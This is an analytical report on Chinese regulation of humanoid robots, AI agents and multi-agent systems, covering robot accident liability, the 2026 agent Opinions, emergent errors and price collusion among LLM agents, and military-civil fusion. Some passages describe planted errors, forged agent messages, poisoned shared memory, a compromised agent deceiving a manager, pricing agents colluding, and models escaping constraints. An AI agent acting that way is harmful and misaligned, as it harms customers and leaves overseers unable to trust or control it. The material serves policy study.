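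聯合新聞網, relaying CNN, reports that some researchers suspect policymakers of another motive: worry that robot partners will further depress China's falling marriage and birth rates. The researchers may be right, but the published reasons concern vulnerable users and unclear limits, and the special protections cover children, elderly people and people with disabilities. According to the same report, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH helped prepare the proposal. They know which safeguards are practical, and at least UBTECH would have to sell its companion robots under the resulting rules. HokMind, which makes very realistic humanoids, has set a limit of its own by leaving flexible sensors out of their skin so that buyers would not use them for sex, 72news.ru reports.

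### A worker hurt after a remote update

Suppose a logistics company buys twenty humanoid robots through an integrator, a firm that fits robots into a workplace. One company built the robots, another supplies the model that serves as their "brain", and a cloud host runs that model. Overnight, the model supplier releases an update that makes the robots better at recognising damaged boxes but worse at recognising kneeling people. That morning, a robot turns round with a box and knocks over a worker who is kneeling to fix a label, breaking her wrist.

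| Party | What it controlled | Records it probably has |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Body, brakes, force limits, whether the robot accepts remote updates | Joint and device logs |
| Model supplier | The new model, its testing and its release | Version history, test results |
| Cloud host | Computing, delays and outages | Access logs |
| Integrator | Speed limits, work zones, safety thresholds at the site | Configuration files |
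| Operator | Where people and robots work, staff training, perhaps approval of updates | Camera footage, rotas, training records |

The Han Kun lawyers list several causes other than the update that could produce the same accident. The integrator may have removed a safety threshold, the operator may have widened the work area, or a remote engineer may have bypassed an approval. Often nobody has a complete account of events, and if the five companies' version numbers, permissions and logs do not match, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

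The injured worker is in a better position than the companies disputing liability. Work-injury insurance, which Chinese employers must fund, pays whether or not anyone was at fault. She can then bring a civil claim against companies other than her employer. Under the Civil Code, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even without fault, and she may sue either the producer or the seller, who then settle the cost between themselves. The companies can divide that cost by contract, but the Han Kun lawyers point out that they cannot cancel the liability that the law imposes.

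The maker has a serious defence under the Product Quality Law, which exempts a producer from liability if it proves that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market. This robot left the factory with an older model that recognised kneeling people. Her lawyer could reply that the original design was defective because the robot's body would carry out any new model's commands without an independent check, such as a scanner that stops the robot short of any obstacle. The reply seems strong on these facts, but a court would have to decide. Producers must also warn customers or recall the product if they discover a defect after sale, so the maker's position would be weaker if it had heard of similar accidents and done nothing.

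The law is less clear about **the model supplier**. The Product Quality Law covers goods processed or made for sale, and it is doubtful whether a model delivered over a network counts. If it does, the supplier put a defective product on the market when it released the update and is strictly liable. If it doesn't, the worker must show that the supplier was careless, for example by never testing the update on people who were kneeling or lying down. She would need the supplier's test records to prove it.

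The cloud host probably has little liability if it only supplied computing, unless an outage or delay contributed to the harm. The integrator would have to explain its speed limits and thresholds. The operator had a duty to train its staff and keep the workplace safe, and investigators would ask whether it could have held back the update until somebody had tested it on site. The Han Kun lawyers advise customers to secure that right in their contracts, so that automatic updates cannot bypass approval for risky functions. They also recommend that suppliers sign their updates digitally, release them in batches and keep a way to restore the old version.

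Releasing an update to a small batch of robots first spares most workers if the update is faulty, but a week without accidents is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a faulty model makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 working hours. Across 500 robots that each work 16 hours a day, it would make five or six in the first week. A first batch of ten robots would work 1,120 hours in a week, and the chance of seeing even one mistake would be about 11%. To find rare faults, the supplier needs deliberate tests with dummies in awkward positions.

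Personal data law also applies, because the evidence includes pictures of the worker and her colleagues. Each company's duties depend on what it did with the pictures. The cloud host usually processes them on someone else's instructions. The model supplier becomes responsible in its own right if it uses them to train its general model. The maker and the operator may share responsibility if they designed a function together to analyse how employees behave.

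The planned ethics standard could make this investigation harder because it calls for prompt deletion, which protects workers' privacy but could destroy the footage before anyone asks for it. An operator that scrapped the damaged robot would also have to wipe its memory. The drafters need an exception that freezes the records after an injury. The tamper-proof identity code is useful but would give investigators only part of what they need. In June 2026 Beijing launched a platform that gives each humanoid a lifelong identity (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). Investigators of this accident already know which robot hit the worker, but they also need to know which model it was running at nine o'clock.

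MOST's guidelines would have helped if they were binding. Under them, developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update and keep a record of it, and partners who develop or integrate a system together should divide responsibility clearly. MOST also holds people, never the machine, ultimately responsible. This is simpler than its 2025 guidelines on driving automation, which the Hong Kong news agency ET Net summarised. In those, the responsible party is usually the driver up to level 2, varies at levels 3 and 4, and is mainly the system at level 5, provided that the blame can be traced to a person or company. The newer rule prevents a company from blaming the robot, but it doesn't help a court decide which of several companies is liable.

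### Slow rules or premature ones

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that the main danger is rules falling behind robots. Liu describes three kinds of delay. Governments are slow to see where robots are working and what changes as a result, slow to act on what they see, and slow to help the people who lose out. Liu puts delay first, arguing that it determines whether governments can catch injuries, market concentration or job losses before they become entrenched. Liu does not claim that delay always hurts more people than the robots do.

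Liu measures regulatory lag from when a change in deployment becomes measurable to when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers funded help. Statements and early consultations don't count, so MIIT's December notice doesn't end the lag. Chinese makers began mass production of humanoids in 2025, and the first mandatory standards for them are unlikely before mid-2028, so the lag for humanoid safety would be about three years. It was much shorter for companion apps, since binding rules followed the CAC's draft within about seven months. Part of the delay therefore comes from the choice of instrument, as MIIT could issue a departmental rule on reporting robot injuries long before it finishes nine technical standards.

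Those who prefer to wait to regulate can cite the Collingridge dilemma, which Liu also discusses. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to shape early, when nobody knows its effects, and hardest to shape once they are plain. A strict rule written now might lock in a design that engineers would otherwise abandon.

The usual emergency stop on an arm bolted to the floor cuts power to the motors while brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting to stay upright, so if it loses power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. If MIIT copied the rule for arms into its mechanical safety standard, makers would have a strong reason to replace legs with wheels, whether or not wheels turn out better. Requiring separate logs for the "brain" and the "cerebellum" would similarly discourage end-to-end designs, which merge the two. The three robot makers involved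 in the ethics proposal could also, without bad intent, describe their own products as the norm.

This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a design, but much weaker against duties to report injuries, record model versions, preserve evidence and be able to undo an update. Those duties make sense whether a robot has legs or wheels, and one network or two. Waiting also has lasting effects, because a robot sold today without secure logs may work for years, and the data it did not record cannot be recovered later.

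Liu's proposals are mostly of the less risky kind. They include regular reports on where robots work and what they do, and duties for each company in proportion to what it controls, with a traceable record from the model to the workplace. The Han Kun lawyers reached nearly the same principle about duties by working from contracts. That principle would have settled much of the warehouse case, in which the model supplier controlled the change that mattered and the worker had no access to its test results.

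The claim that delay is the biggest risk is harder to accept. Liu admits that direct evidence on robots with general models is thin, that they may spread slowly, and that companies may manipulate the figures they report. The sample thresholds for a warehouse are also only illustrations. A review would start if robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%, or if one platform controlled over half of a region's automated capacity. Liu would have warehouses report safety incidents, but neither threshold uses them, so no number of injuries would start a review on its own.

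For the safety of a single robot, record-keeping rules are the most urgent. MIIT could require records immediately, write the riskier design rules as required outcomes, and set a date for revising them. For instance, a stop rule could require a robot to come to rest without hitting or falling on anyone nearby, and let makers decide how.

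## Human oversight of agents that act in groups

After an accident involving one robot, investigators can start with the machine that did the damage. When several agents work together, the damage may come from how they reacted to one another, even if each stayed within what its owner allowed. The CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued China's main policy on agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见), on 8 May 2026. It gives officials substantial guidance on overseeing a single agent but much less on overseeing a group.

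### What the May 2026 Opinions contain

According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the three agencies define agents by what they can do on their own, from perceiving to executing. The definition can therefore cover a robot as easily as a program on a phone.

The Opinions begin with four principles. Agents must be "safe and controllable", with safety, reliability and trustworthiness as minimum conditions from research to sale. They should spread in an orderly way, under existing law and industry self-regulation. Innovation should drive their development. Practical use should also drive it, starting with the easier cases.

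Thirty-eight numbered items follow the principles. Four are about technical foundations, ten about safety and governance, and five about building up an industry. The other 19 are places to use agents.

| Area | Application scenarios |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Research exploration; help with research and development |
| Industry | Manufacturing; energy and resources; transport; farming; finance |
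| Consumption | Phones, cars and other devices; culture and tourism; commercial services |
| Public welfare | Education; health care; human resources; information services |
| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; urban governance; tendering and bidding |

These uses range from modest ones, such as answering customers at night, to sensitive ones, including credit approval, the review of evidence in court cases, and "public opinion guidance". The agencies also want "embodied agents" for cleaning, warehousing, disaster rescue and handling hazardous materials, and want to explore using them in childcare and elderly care.

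The most important safety item divides decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The agencies give no examples, but for an office purchasing agent the tiers might cover choosing a new supplier, paying a large invoice and reordering paper, respectively. The user keeps the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent may not go beyond its authorisation. The final say is only useful if the user finds out in time and can reverse the action, which is usually possible for a paper order but not for an email already sent to a customer.

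The agencies call for tools that detect abnormal behaviour and strengthen four abilities: to discover, intervene, block and recover (发现、干预、阻断、恢复 in the Chinese text that Sinocism, a newsletter on China, prints beside its translation). They do not explain what recovery would involve. This is a task for developers of safety tools rather than a legal duty. It has no deadline, no company has to install the tools, and it appears in the chapter on technical foundations, not the one on safety. Elsewhere, the agencies call for built-in rules, review by people and machines together, and verifiable records of what agents do in key settings, possibly on a blockchain.

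Supervision will depend on the setting. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator will decide where agents may work and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies will rely on companies' own compliance checks, reports and platform rules. An ordinary company's purchasing agent would probably come under this lighter supervision.

### Guidance, not an enforceable rule

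The Interim Measures on AI services that imitate human personality took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The Opinions are a separate text and did not become enforceable on that date. The two are easy to confuse because the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued both, though the police ministry and the market regulator joined them in issuing the Measures.

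The two texts differ in legal form. The agencies published the Measures on 10 April as Order No. 21, with a start date and a list of the laws they are based on, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners. The Opinions have no order number, start date or penalties. The Measures would not cover most purchasing agents, since they apply to sustained emotional interaction and exclude tools such as customer service assistants.

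Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls the Opinions a policy document and finds that China has no dedicated binding rules for agents yet. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the Opinions under "Laws and Regulations" but describes them as a "policy framework". General law, including the Personal Information Protection Law, still applies to agents, as it does to robots.

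MIIT's notice of November 2026 on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents has more force, because these devices must pass network-access tests before sale. The Chinese technology site Yesky lists the main requirements. Makers must show in those tests that the agent and the device work together properly, and the agent should have a unique identity code. A company that wants to upgrade the agent remotely must send MIIT a plan beforehand and a report afterwards. App stores must get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may call their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not agreed. People's Daily Online compared this to requiring phone agents to hold a work licence.

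### OpenClaw: promotion and restriction at once

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging apps. Early in 2026 it set off a craze in China known as "raising lobsters" (养龙虾), after the program's mascot. The law firm Reed Smith calls OpenClaw and similar tools a turning point in the practical use of AI, and warns multinational companies that running them may create risks under Chinese law.

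In March 2026, according to Bloomberg, Chinese government agencies and state banks warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers, while local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were drafting subsidies for companies that built on it. Both reactions make sense, because an agent's ability to read every file and send messages makes it useful but also dangerous on a bank's network.

The Opinions came two months later, and an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China explained them in similar terms. In the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official praised agents for making work and life easier, but said their high autonomy and wide permissions risk privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. Xinhua's report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*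 (2026), has both regulation and innovation in its title. China Policy notes that the government blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, about two weeks before the Opinions came out.

Promotion has moved faster since then. Xinhua reported in November that the share of Chinese companies using agents had risen from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The same report cites a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% had made a return on the investment. On the restrictive side, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released a non-binding guide on 1 July to deploying agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guide as support for users from first assessing an agent to retiring it.

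Beijing's ten measures of October 2026 are also more specific about promoting agents than about supervising them. The city offers up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects and wants agents to complete longer chains of tasks, Science and Technology Daily reported. Officials promise only to "explore" a tiered system of supervision. Longer chains give an agent more chances to go wrong before a person checks the result, so they increase the need for supervision, and the city has not yet decided how to provide it.

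### Why approving each agent may not be enough

The main worry about groups rests on a short argument:

1. Officials supervise an identified agent and the person or company that authorised it.
2. A group of agents can behave in ways that come from their interactions, which nobody authorised.
3. Approving every agent therefore does not make the group safe.

The description of supervision is mostly accurate. The three tiers concern a user and that user's agent, the identity codes in the national interconnection standard belong to single agents, and recalls apply to products. The Opinions do recognise the problem, since they aim to prevent "systemic risks" and call for research on how agents cooperate and resolve conflicts. But they do not make anyone responsible for a group whose members belong to different owners.

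The MIIT notice comes closest, because app developers have to agree before agents can call their apps, so a person authorises the connection between the two programs. But a person can approve every connection in a chain without considering what the whole chain will do.

If every agent's limits are tight enough, no combination of their actions can do much harm, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that limits on single agents can never protect a group. The main question is whether the agents would still be useful under such tight limits.

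### Three purchasing agents

Suppose a hospital group, a distributor and a valve maker each use a purchasing agent. Each agent has a valid identity code, and a manager at each company has authorised its agent to order up to 30% more than current demand when demand is rising. The hospitals normally need 1,000 valves a week, but one week they need 1,100.

1. The hospital group's agent notices the increase and orders 1,430 valves, which is 1,100 plus 30%.
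2. The distributor's agent knows nothing about the hospitals' real needs. It treats 1,430 as the demand and orders 1,859.
3. The valve maker's agent treats 1,859 as the demand and buys parts for 2,417.

A 10% rise in real demand has led the valve maker to buy parts for 2.2 times as many valves as the hospitals need. Nobody authorised that total, although every agent kept within its own authorisation. The valve maker's agent may then raise its prices because parts look scarce, and the hospital group's agent may take the higher price as a sign of shortage and order again. Human buyers make the same mistake, which supply-chain managers call the bullwhip effect, but agents could go through the cycle in minutes.

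Requiring the managers to approve each order would not help much, because each has the final say over only one agent and information about only one link in the chain. The hospital manager would see an order for 1,430 valves, which includes a reasonable margin for a busy week. The distributor's manager would see that a customer had ordered 1,430 and that an order of 1,859 was within the usual limit.

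A fixed ceiling of 1,100 on every agent would stop the escalation, but it would leave the hospitals short of valves if they suddenly needed 2,000 in an emergency. It would be better to give all three agents the hospitals' actual usage, so that they respond to the same 1,100. But somebody would have to persuade three companies to share data they may consider confidential, and the Opinions do not assign that job to anyone.

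Responsibility is also unclear. In China's first case on AI hallucination, according to Legal 500, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI has no legal personality and that a platform is liable only if it was at fault. If courts apply the same principle here, the distributor with hundreds of unsold valves would struggle to prove that anyone was at fault, whereas the worker in the robot accident could cite a faulty update.

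### Experiments on groups of agents

#### Errors that spread

In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers tested six frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They planted one false statement in the instructions of the first agent to receive the task, then calculated the share of agents that had adopted the error after each message. In chain-shaped workflows, including ones built with LangChain and MetaGPT, the error passed from one agent to the next. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

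The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. An agent that hears the same claim from two other agents tends to treat it as more reliable, even though both may have got it from the same source, so the messages reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

The 100% figure measures how a team reacts to an error, not how often teams fail. Because natural errors are too irregular to measure consistently, the researchers put the false statement into standing instructions, where it could keep influencing the first agent. An error made only once might disappear sooner.

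Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, gives other reasons why errors spread between organisations. Agents that pass on work in ordinary language have more ways to express a mistake than agents that fill in fixed fields. Agents built on the same model also tend to share its blind spots, so they are less likely to correct each other. The study cites an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A bad plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

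These experiments only partly support the worry about groups. The trouble started with one faulty member, so a good enough test of that member could have prevented it. The three purchasing agents are a harder case because none of them made an error.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) suggests that tests of single agents can reveal more about a group than the argument assumes. It introduces REPA, a model that predicts how strongly errors will spread in a team. The researchers measure how each agent responds when it receives an error, then combine the measurements according to who passes work to whom. If the distributor's agent and the valve maker's agent each pass on a wrong figure 80% of the time, an error by the hospital group's agent would get through both 64% of the time. The researchers found that, across several models and workflows, their method captured which teams were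 more prone than others to spreading errors.

The method requires a map of the connections. A company that runs all its own agents has one. In a chain that crosses three companies, each company may know only its direct customers and suppliers, and the connections may change whenever an agent finds a cheaper seller.

#### Prices that rise without an agreement

Experiments on pricing are better evidence for behaviour that nobody authorised. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, researchers had language-model agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, and compared the results with the price that competing sellers would choose if they ignored the future. Some agents had instructions to value future profits highly, which the researchers call "patient". *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives these results:

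| Patient sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

If the competitive price of a valve were 100 yuan, three such agents would charge about 136. Short-sighted agents priced competitively. Oddly, three sellers raised prices more than two did, although collusion normally becomes harder as sellers are added. The exact numbers probably depend on the set-up. The fall at four and five sellers fits the usual theory. Coordination also collapsed when language-model agents competed with agents that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method.

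*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, who found that agents could reach high prices without being told to collude, and that small changes in their instructions made a large difference. They often found concern about starting a price war in the agents' written plans, especially in the group that charged more. A manager who read either set of instructions would probably have approved it.

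High prices alone do not prove collusion, however. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that sellers in a cartel must threaten to answer any price cut with cuts of their own that make it unprofitable. The paper therefore tests how an agent reacts to a price cut, and compares it with programs that cannot collude and with others known to punish rivals. An agent that charges 136 yuan whatever its rivals do overcharges customers without being part of a cartel. For a regulator, such an agent and a cartel cause the same harm, but more competition might cure one and not the other.

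The results matter for the Opinions because the 19 uses the agencies list include agents managing tendering and bidding from end to end. If suppliers also use agents, a tender with two or three bidders is close to the conditions in which prices rose most. The agencies want fair evaluation and efficient supervision of bids, but an agent that evaluates bids fairly would still choose the lowest of several inflated offers.

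#### Members under someone else's control

An attacker who controls one agent can plant an error, as the researchers did in *From Spark to Fire*. Lawyers writing about the Opinions on the legal site Mondaq say an attacker might forge or replay messages between agents, register a fake agent that looks like one of the group, or slip a false refund policy into a memory that several customer-service agents share. In another of their examples, somebody corrupts a medical knowledge base, a treatment agent changes a patient's medicine as a result, and a nursing agent spreads the wrong plan to other patients.

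The planted-error experiment is reasonable evidence of how far such an attack could go inside a team that trusts its members. It is weaker evidence about companies that check one another's messages. A distributor might well question an order for ten times the usual number of valves, but would probably not question an order for 1,430.

### From software agents to physical swarms

All of these experiments used software agents, so they are only indirect evidence about groups of robots or drones. They are most relevant where language models direct the machines. Xinhua reports that in a Nanjing warehouse of the telecoms company ZTE, several agents decide where boxes go among more than 100,000 storage places, and shuttles, lifts and stacking machines move them. One agent rearranges stock at night and has cut the distance travelled for picking from over 400,000 metres a month to 160,000. If these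 agents adopted a false stock figure from one another, the machines would move the wrong boxes.

The results apply less well to a swarm whose members follow simple rules and exchange only positions and headings. Numbers are less easily misunderstood than sentences, and a drone can use its own sensors to check a neighbour's report of an obstacle. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically how such a group will behave, as with the four robots in a ring, although a single jammed robot pulled the others off course.

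The pricing experiments are probably of little relevance to a fleet with a single owner, because its members are not competing. They could be relevant if rival delivery companies used agents to bid for road space or charging points.

The software experiments also leave out problems that physical groups have, such as failed radio links, drained batteries and collisions. A software team can often restore yesterday's files, but a fleet of robots cannot undo a collision, so blocking has to come early. To estimate the danger as a percentage, researchers would need to repeat the experiments with real robots, planting a false position in one and counting how many others act on it.

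### What could make a group safer

The most common proposals are identity registries, logs, limits on whole groups and human approval at chosen points. *New Memo*, from a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation held with Brookings, includes versions of several of these. It also includes continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and tests in which agents interact with other systems. The memo is about multi-agent AI in general, not China, but much of it would fit the Chinese programme.

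China is furthest ahead with registries. Identity codes would show immediately which three companies' agents took part in the valve orders, and would make it harder for an attacker to register a fake distributor. But they would not have triggered an alarm, because all three agents were genuine.

Logs help most when investigators can link them. The hospital group's records show an order for 1,430 valves and the distributor's show an order for 1,859, but neither company's log shows why the numbers grew. If each order carried the reference number of the order that prompted it, an investigator could trace the orders back to the original 1,100. This requirement would fit well with the agencies' idea of verifiable records. In November, 20 organisations including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary convention on trust and connections between agents, Science and Technology Daily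 reported. They could agree on a common system of reference numbers without waiting for a law.

Limits on a group deal with the problem more directly. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can impose hard constraints such as computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown. This argument is strong for a single agent but can be weaker for a group if the limits apply to each member separately. Ten agents with a credit ceiling of 100,000 yuan each can together spend a million, and an agent near its ceiling could pass the next purchase to another. The ceiling should therefore apply to the owner's total spending, including spending by any helper agents.

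When the agents have several owners, no one is well placed to set the limit. A registration platform like the one the agencies want to explore could set it, for example by pausing new orders when they exceed hospital use by more than half. That rule would have applied to the 1,859-valve order but not the 1,430-valve order. However, the platform would need sales data from every company, and its operator would gain the power to halt trade. *Institutional AI* (2026) takes a more open approach to collusion, with public "governance graphs" that apply to the whole market. Public rules let companies see and dispute the reason for an intervention.

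Shutdown also needs more thought when agents act in a group than when one acts alone. Switching off the distributor's agent would stop the excess orders, but it would also stop deliveries that hospitals need. A safer command would block new orders above the normal level and let existing ones continue. The companies would have to agree on this command in advance and test whether agents that lose contact with a partner respond sensibly or rush to buy elsewhere.

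The pricing results suggest that variety helps, so competition authorities could also check whether all the bidders in a tender use the same model, or require a wider mix of models. They could do this without access to the agents' reasoning, although real variety may be hard to achieve if there are only a few large model suppliers.

Human approval works best at a few points where a mistake becomes expensive and the reviewer has information that the agents lack. In the valve chain, that point is probably just before the maker buys parts, and the reviewer should see the hospitals' actual use beside the proposed order. Reviewers who had to approve every step would get tired and click "yes" without checking. Even a well-placed reviewer can be misled by the agents, so the evidence for a decision should come from outside the group. The lawyers on Mondaq describe a manager who approves an urgent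 payment because a compromised finance agent gives a convincing explanation based on a fake invoice.

### The Qiushi warning

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to "Trump on superintelligence", a LessWrong post from that month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

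The essay gives Chinese officials who want stricter controls a Party journal to cite, but it is not an instruction to any ministry and does not change the Opinions, in which catastrophic risk has a small place. It also conflicts with the view that quotas and shutdown will always be enough. If a model can get round its constraints, companies cannot rely on the agent to respect its spending limit, so the bank or payment service has to refuse any transaction over the limit. The same precaution would help with groups of agents that are not trying to escape.

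## Military use of robots and swarms

China's robot and agent programmes are officially civilian, but many analysts abroad argue that they strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. This argument requires that civilian and military machines use much the same technology, that the same institutions work on both, that the PLA wants the technology, and that engineers can adapt products built for warehouses to survive in war. There is good evidence that the technology overlaps and that the PLA is interested in it, but it is harder to show that civilian products can be adapted successfully for war.

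### What the new export rule covers

From 29 December 2026, exporters in China will need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad, along with some joints, software and technology. The Ministry of Commerce and the customs authority announced the rule on 30 November, and the full text appears in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). A robot that walks on feet needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

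- it weighs at least 80 kg with batteries, or 65 kg without them
- it works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below
- it can communicate by radio set (电台) or satellite
- it can reach 20 km/h
- it can travel 15 km
- it can jump 60 cm
- it can climb over an obstacle 30 cm high

Robots with wheels on their legs have higher limits for movement, such as 25 km/h instead of 20.

The ministry says it controls these items because they are clearly "dual-use", with civilian uses as well as military ones such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. This is strong evidence that civilian and military uses overlap because it comes from the government that promotes the industry. However, the government may have other motives. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that Beijing could be using its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains as leverage,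 and the dual-use label allows the ministry to demand a licence.

The controls on software overlap more with the civilian programmes than the controls on robots do. They cover robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The state's innovation centres and training grounds develop or use most of these. The ten controlled technologies also include task decision-making and cooperative work by swarms of robots (多机协同集群作业).

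Finished two-legged robots are exempt from China's export controls unless they could be assembled into a controlled machine. Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential. Not all Chinese experts agree. Song Zhongping, a military commentator quoted in Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026), says that humanoids could carry supplies on the battlefield and could be modified into lethal weapons. The ministry's list is also hard to reconcile with the exemption. It defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs, and it also controls technology for dexterous hands, which robot dogs rarely have. Under a literal reading, a company could export a humanoid without a licence but would need one to export the technology for its hands.

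The thresholds also miss some of the robots that have already carried guns. *China's War Wolves* (2026), by Singleton, Burnham and colleagues at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes rifle-carrying variants of Unitree's small robot dogs in PLA exercises. Head Topics quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who expects the rule to have little effect on Unitree's many small, light models. (Her view depends on reading 电台 as a radio set. If it meant any radio signal, every robot dog with Wi-Fi would need a licence.)

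In 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot companies in a public pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots. The pledge cannot stop a buyer from mounting a rifle on a robot, and small robot dogs are easy to buy. 1news.az's *China introduces restrictions on robot exports* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers worldwide shipped about 35,000 four-legged robots in the first half of 2026, nearly 90% of them Chinese.

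### Universities that work for both sides

Chinese officials call the sharing of people, money and technology between the civilian and defence sectors "military-civil fusion" (军民融合). Universities are an obvious channel for it. Hannas and colleagues counted 16 embodied AI papers from Beihang University and 13 from the Beijing Institute of Technology. Both belong to the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry. The two universities account for 29 of the 199 papers credited to the twelve leading institutions, or about 15%.

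That share is modest, and the papers may have nothing to do with weapons. Because the search counted uses of a fashionable phrase, it probably also missed military research described in other terms. Better evidence of shared institutions comes from Beijing's decision at the end of 2024 to give Beihang, Tsinghua and three other institutes "key laboratory" status in embodied intelligence. At least three of the eight universities that plan to offer a degree in the subject are among the Seven Sons.

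Two of the researchers who defined collective intelligence have similar connections. Wu Wenjun is at Beihang, and Wang Huaimin is at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces. Much of their joint work, however, was about open-source software. A shared institution makes it easier to transfer research to the military, but the research still has to be useful to an army.

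Commissions are therefore more informative about military use than affiliations are. According to the South China Morning Post article *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says*, the PLA commissioned a leading Beijing university to improve the coordination of multiple drones and bought a complete combat system from a drone maker in Chengdu. Both examples come from a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

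### What the armed forces ask for

In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The Party's October 2025 recommendations, on which the State Council had to base the defence chapter of the Five-Year Plan, repeat this aim and add the means to counter such forces. The Party also wants "new quality productive forces", its phrase for high-technology industry, and "new quality combat capability" to strengthen each other. This is a clear statement of intent to transfer technology between industry and the military, although it specifies no robot, budget or factory.

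The PLA's tenders show in more detail what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Others were for ways to move data within swarms of different types of unmanned machines, algorithms to resist jamming, and robot dogs for surveillance.

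A system that directs 80 aircraft from one place isn't necessarily a swarm, and neither is a centrally steered light show. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) traces the idea of a single command node coordinating dozens of drones back to at least 2020, but that arrangement wouldn't necessarily be a swarm either.

The study is limited as evidence about robots because Probasco and colleagues mostly left out requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover separately. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the requests were for prototypes. They withhold references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. The most important limit is that a request does not show that anyone delivered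 a working product. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone fulfilled it.

Contract awards are a step closer to adoption. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. State-owned firms and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still make up eleven of the fifteen biggest winners. The PLA does buy from civilian companies, but typically only once from each, so a robot start-up with a city subsidy is probably not yet an important military supplier.

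### Does the transfer work?

Civilian technology has changed the war in Ukraine. Both armies have used large numbers of consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI, even though it suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Soldiers added explosives and learned to fly them within weeks. Neither army needed a programme of military-civil fusion to get the drones, because they were commercial products. If China's civilian robots become cheap and good, its opponents may be able to adapt them too, unless Beijing restricts exports. The licence rule therefore matters more for China's advantage over its opponents than for its own military capacity.

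Sensors are another example of transfer through the market. Chinese companies account for nearly 80% of global sales of LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to map surroundings and helps cars and robots avoid obstacles. Singleton and colleagues think they can see LiDAR units on vehicles in footage of the September 2025 military parade, judging from appearance alone. Large civilian sales make such parts cheaper for the PLA, even when they aren't designed for military use.

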